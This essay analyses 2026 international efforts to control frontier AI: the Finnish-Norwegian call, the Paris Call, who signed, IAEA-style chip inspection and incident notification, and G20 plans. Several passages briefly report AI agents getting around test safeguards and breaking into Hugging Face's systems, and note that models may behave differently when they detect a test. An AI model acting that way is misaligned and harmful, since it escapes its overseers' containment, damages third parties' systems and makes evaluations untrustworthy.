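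It is unclear even which states would meet. Under the official English text, the institution would convene states when thresholds are crossed, presumably by anyone. Governments would then meet to deal with a shared danger, and Kenya would have a seat. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reprints a Norwegian summary from the news agency NTB in which the institution would summon the states that cross the thresholds. That meeting would be closer to a hearing for the country at fault. A treaty could provide for both kinds of meeting, but they need different rules about who attends and who votes.

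The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real systems. But their main remedy is more testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. Their text would have been stronger if they had also demanded containment rules for the testers.

They did not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That probably helped to collect signatures. It also means a government could accept all three demands without agreeing to stop a model.

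### Who signed and who didn't

News reports gave different totals, partly because some counted leaders and others counted countries. The Finnish president's office announced 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). There were more leaders than countries because two were Finns and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The other signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Turkey, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. The list was still open to others.

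The original 20 countries have about 490 million people, roughly 6 percent of the world's population. The coalition that Conjecture and ControlAI propose would need 20 percent before it took effect. But the group is more varied than most in AI diplomacy, with African states, Gulf monarchies and European democracies all supporting the same sentence about verification.

The United States and China did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch either, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* adds Italy and Poland to the list of non-signatories. Von der Leyen signed, but her signature doesn't bind the EU's members, which were divided. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. Britain's absence was also conspicuous because it has one of the strongest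 government testing bodies.

Stubb said he wanted to build momentum to bring in other countries, and argued that guardrails were in both superpowers' interest (SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*). There was little sign of that momentum in Washington that week. Two days before the launch, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked what an appeal could change, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, partly conceded the implied doubt. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced work. That seems a fair defence. The appeal required almost nothing of its signatories, so it proves little about what they would give up for a limit, but it put verification and thresholds on the agenda of leaders who had been talking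 mainly about access.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security cites the Finnish-Norwegian appeal as part of its groundwork. Unlike the appeal, it was signed by developers as well as governments.

The official lists of signatories to the Paris declaration don't match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The three added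 countries may have signed late, since the declaration remained open. But the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that leaders of eight countries joined Macron's talks, and those eight plus France are the nine on the Dutch list, so the countries may have been copied from a list of participants.

The texts also differ. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The same sentence on the Canadian page leaves out "verification". The omission may be left over from an earlier draft, but the published pages don't show which version Canada's government endorsed.

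The signatories agreed on more of the main points than earlier groups had. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This commitment covers the stage before release, which the EU's AI Act mostly exempts.

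However, the declaration leaves developers to decide whether to use a shutdown mechanism. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they will be the first to judge what is appropriate. The safety standards are those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so signing does not create standards in a country that has none. The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

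*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. CeSIA helped organise the Red Lines campaign, so it was comparing the declaration with a much more demanding text. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed technical cooperation and said that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, a position that would be hard to reconcile with a common threshold.

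| Effort | Agreed threshold | Verification | Body that convenes states | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summits, 2023–2026 | Promised in Seoul, still missing | Joint tests by willing institutes | Each host, at growing intervals | None |
| Council of Europe convention | None for capabilities | Members report on themselves | A conference of members | No penalty |
| Red Lines call | Left to governments | Left to governments | None proposed | Demanded, without details |
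| UN panel and dialogue | None | None | The dialogue, once a year | None |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Left to a future institution | Independent evaluators, later the institution | The same institution | None |
| Paris Call | Left to national authorities | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Under study | None |

### What a nuclear-style agency could inspect

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is popular because the IAEA sets standards, sends inspectors and reports violations to governments, which is what Finland and Norway are calling for. How well the IAEA model would work for AI depends on what the inspectors would examine.

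Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check it. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect a loss. The goal is about a month for separated plutonium, which a country could quickly turn into a weapon.

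The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000. It should end the year with 115,000. If inspectors count 113,000, then 2,000 are missing.

Whether that matters depends on the threshold. At full speed, which real training runs don't reach, 2,000 of these chips perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need 58 days to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about 19 months to reach California's 10^26. If governments wanted to catch anyone who could reach 10^26 within a year, the "significant quantity" would be around 3,200 chips. For 10^25 it would be around 320, which is much easier to hide. Governments therefore have to agree on the threshold before anyone can work out how many inspectors the agency needs or how often they should visit.

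The comparison works best for counting chips. But a count doesn't show what the chips are doing, and the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need records of each large job and some way to check them, such as measurements of power use or network traffic. Developers would worry that inspectors might pass trade secrets to a rival.

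Trained models are even harder to account for. A stocktake can reveal a theft of plutonium because some is missing, but it can't reveal that somebody has copied a model's weights, because the original is still there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An agency could inspect how well a company guards its weights, but it could never confirm that no other copies exist.

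A model's abilities are also harder to measure reliably than uranium enrichment, for which two competent laboratories should get nearly the same result. Two teams testing the same model can reach different conclusions because one is better at drawing out what it can do, or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold would therefore depend partly on judgment, and the developer's government would have strong reasons to contest it.

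Even in its own field, the International Atomic Energy Agency has had trouble detecting secret weapons work and enforcing the rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which allows visits to undeclared places at short notice, but countries can choose whether to accept it. The agency also can't punish violations itself. Its board reports them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The board reported North Korea in 1993. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

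The comparison also has a political problem. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to accept full inspections, and they choose which civilian sites to open to the agency. This made some sense because the treaty was designed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect Finland and Kenya thoroughly, but the United States and China only where they agreed. Støre and Stubb want almost the reverse, since the models that worry them are already in those two countries.

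The IAEA's less famous work on accident notification fits AI better. The Soviet Union told other countries about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 two days after it happened, and only once a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By that September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to promptly notify, directly or through the IAEA, any others that a nuclear accident might affect. A similar convention for AI would need a definition of a serious incident, but not a chip count or a capability threshold. It would also require the American government to notify Kenya if an American company's AI agents shut down Kenya's payment system.

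### A universal body or a club

Stubb told Politico that he would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the United Nations, but that governments should keep their options open so that nobody rejects the agency merely for being part of the UN. DCNews takes this as a reference to Trump. Støre thought the G7 and the G20 were more focused than the UN. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China.

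A universal body has the better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because every country exposed to the risk gets a seat. China also says it favours this form. The drawback is that a universal body would take a long time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its full inspections of countries' nuclear material began only in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in 2026 would reach full strength in the 2040s.

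A club of countries can start sooner and offer its members something in return. The G7 could, for example, make accepting common tests a condition of joining its proposed "trusted partners" scheme. Sam Altman told G7 leaders in June, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. But nobody announced a safety condition for the scheme.

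The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best precedent for an agreement that starts with a group of countries and gains members over time. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it. The treaty set numerical limits on production and consumption, required yearly reports, and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them. Members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds all members. Every UN member has since joined.

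The protocol met all four requirements from early on, and its voting rule would suit AI well because AI thresholds go out of date. But it had two advantages that an AI club may lack. The United States, the largest producer of the chemicals, was among the first to sign. Manufacturers could also develop and sell substitutes, whereas an AI developer that has to withhold its best model has no obvious substitute to sell.

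Clubs that admit others later also tend to admit them on terms already set. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, and being on its list of weak performers makes a country's banks more expensive to deal with. This has been quite an effective way to enforce rules without a treaty. But most of the countries under its standards had no part in writing the original ones, and Schoemaker criticizes the AI blocs of July 2026 for the same reason.

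*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests a way to combine the two forms. It argues that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from cross-border AI risks unless they cooperate, and that national policies and markets won't share AI's benefits fairly. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and a forum for negotiation, then add detailed protocols later. The Montreal Protocol grew out of such a convention, signed in Vienna in 1985. For AI, every country could join a convention on incident reports and access to expertise, while a smaller group ready to open its data centres negotiated a protocol on training limits. The risk is that the convention comes into force but the protocol never follows.

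### Enforcing the law that already exists

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, immediately objected to the Finnish-Norwegian call. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said politicians were overlooking the real problem, a loss of control over the companies rather than the technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and the laws against hacking. He expected the reckless behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

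He is right about the delay, and the call doesn't prevent governments from enforcing their own laws while they negotiate. The European Commission has had the power to fine frontier developers since August and has so far only sent questions. Leaders who ask for a new institution while their existing one hesitates can be accused of preferring the easier task.

Existing law is weaker than Spielkamp suggests. The AI Act contains no prison sentences, and it caps fines so that only a company with a turnover above €33 billion could be fined €1 billion. Laws against hacking generally punish people who break in deliberately. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company had the state of mind the statute requires. Enforcement also comes after the harm, and mostly in rich countries with capable regulators. Hugging Face can go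 to court in New York or Paris, but a clinic in a country with no AI law and an overworked prosecutor would need help from abroad.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued in March 2026 that governments would probably make rapid progress on AI only after a crisis. The history of the nuclear convention on accident notification fits that view. Governments adopted it five months after Chernobyl, partly because IAEA experts had already written guidelines on notification, which had attracted little interest until then. Because a draft that is ignored at first can become a treaty after a crisis, there is probably no better argument for negotiating details now, even if no major power is ready to sign.

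The break-in of July 2026 was a small test of the same idea. Within four months it helped produce the Finnish-Norwegian call, the Paris Call and a US-Chinese agreement to create an incident channel, but none of these set a limit on building or releasing a model. The harm was modest, and a worse incident might have produced more, though even Chernobyl didn't lead to international limits on reactors. Governments agreed to warn and help each other, and a separate convention on nuclear safety, which relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, followed only in 1994. Waiting for a crisis before setting limits also defeats their purpose, which is to prevent one, particularly if the first serious accident could be irreversible.

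*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, December 2026) argues that the United States and China must both take part. Epoch AI's estimates support this. By those estimates, a group of all other countries would cover only about 18 percent of the computing power added since 2022, or about 90 percent if the United States joined.

This objection seems decisive for limits on training, but less so for the rest of what the Finnish-Norwegian and Paris signatories want. They can share incident reports, agree on a format for test results and require developers to submit to testing before selling in their markets, all without American or Chinese consent, though Washington may retaliate. They can also write their rules so that the two powers could join later. For instance, a threshold of 10^26 operations would match California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The two powers could also begin by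 taking part without signing, as Bessent did at Macron's meeting.

### Plans for 2027

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). This went further than his position in September, when he only welcomed the idea of exploring an institution. He cannot make governments meet the deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press them for the remaining eleven months.

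Two meetings fall within that year. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency, and after the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. His government presents the agenda as both managing risks and gaining benefits, such as better treatments for cancer and dementia.

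The G20 is suited to the hardest part of the task, agreeing on a threshold, because its members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union. But it has no inspectors or permanent staff, so another body would have to verify compliance. Its leaders also decide by consensus, so a single government can block the text. The Geneva meeting will have more countries and looser rules, so it is a better place for an agreement on incident notification. Switzerland would need to have a draft ready by the spring, with a definition of an incident that covers tests that go wrong inside a company.
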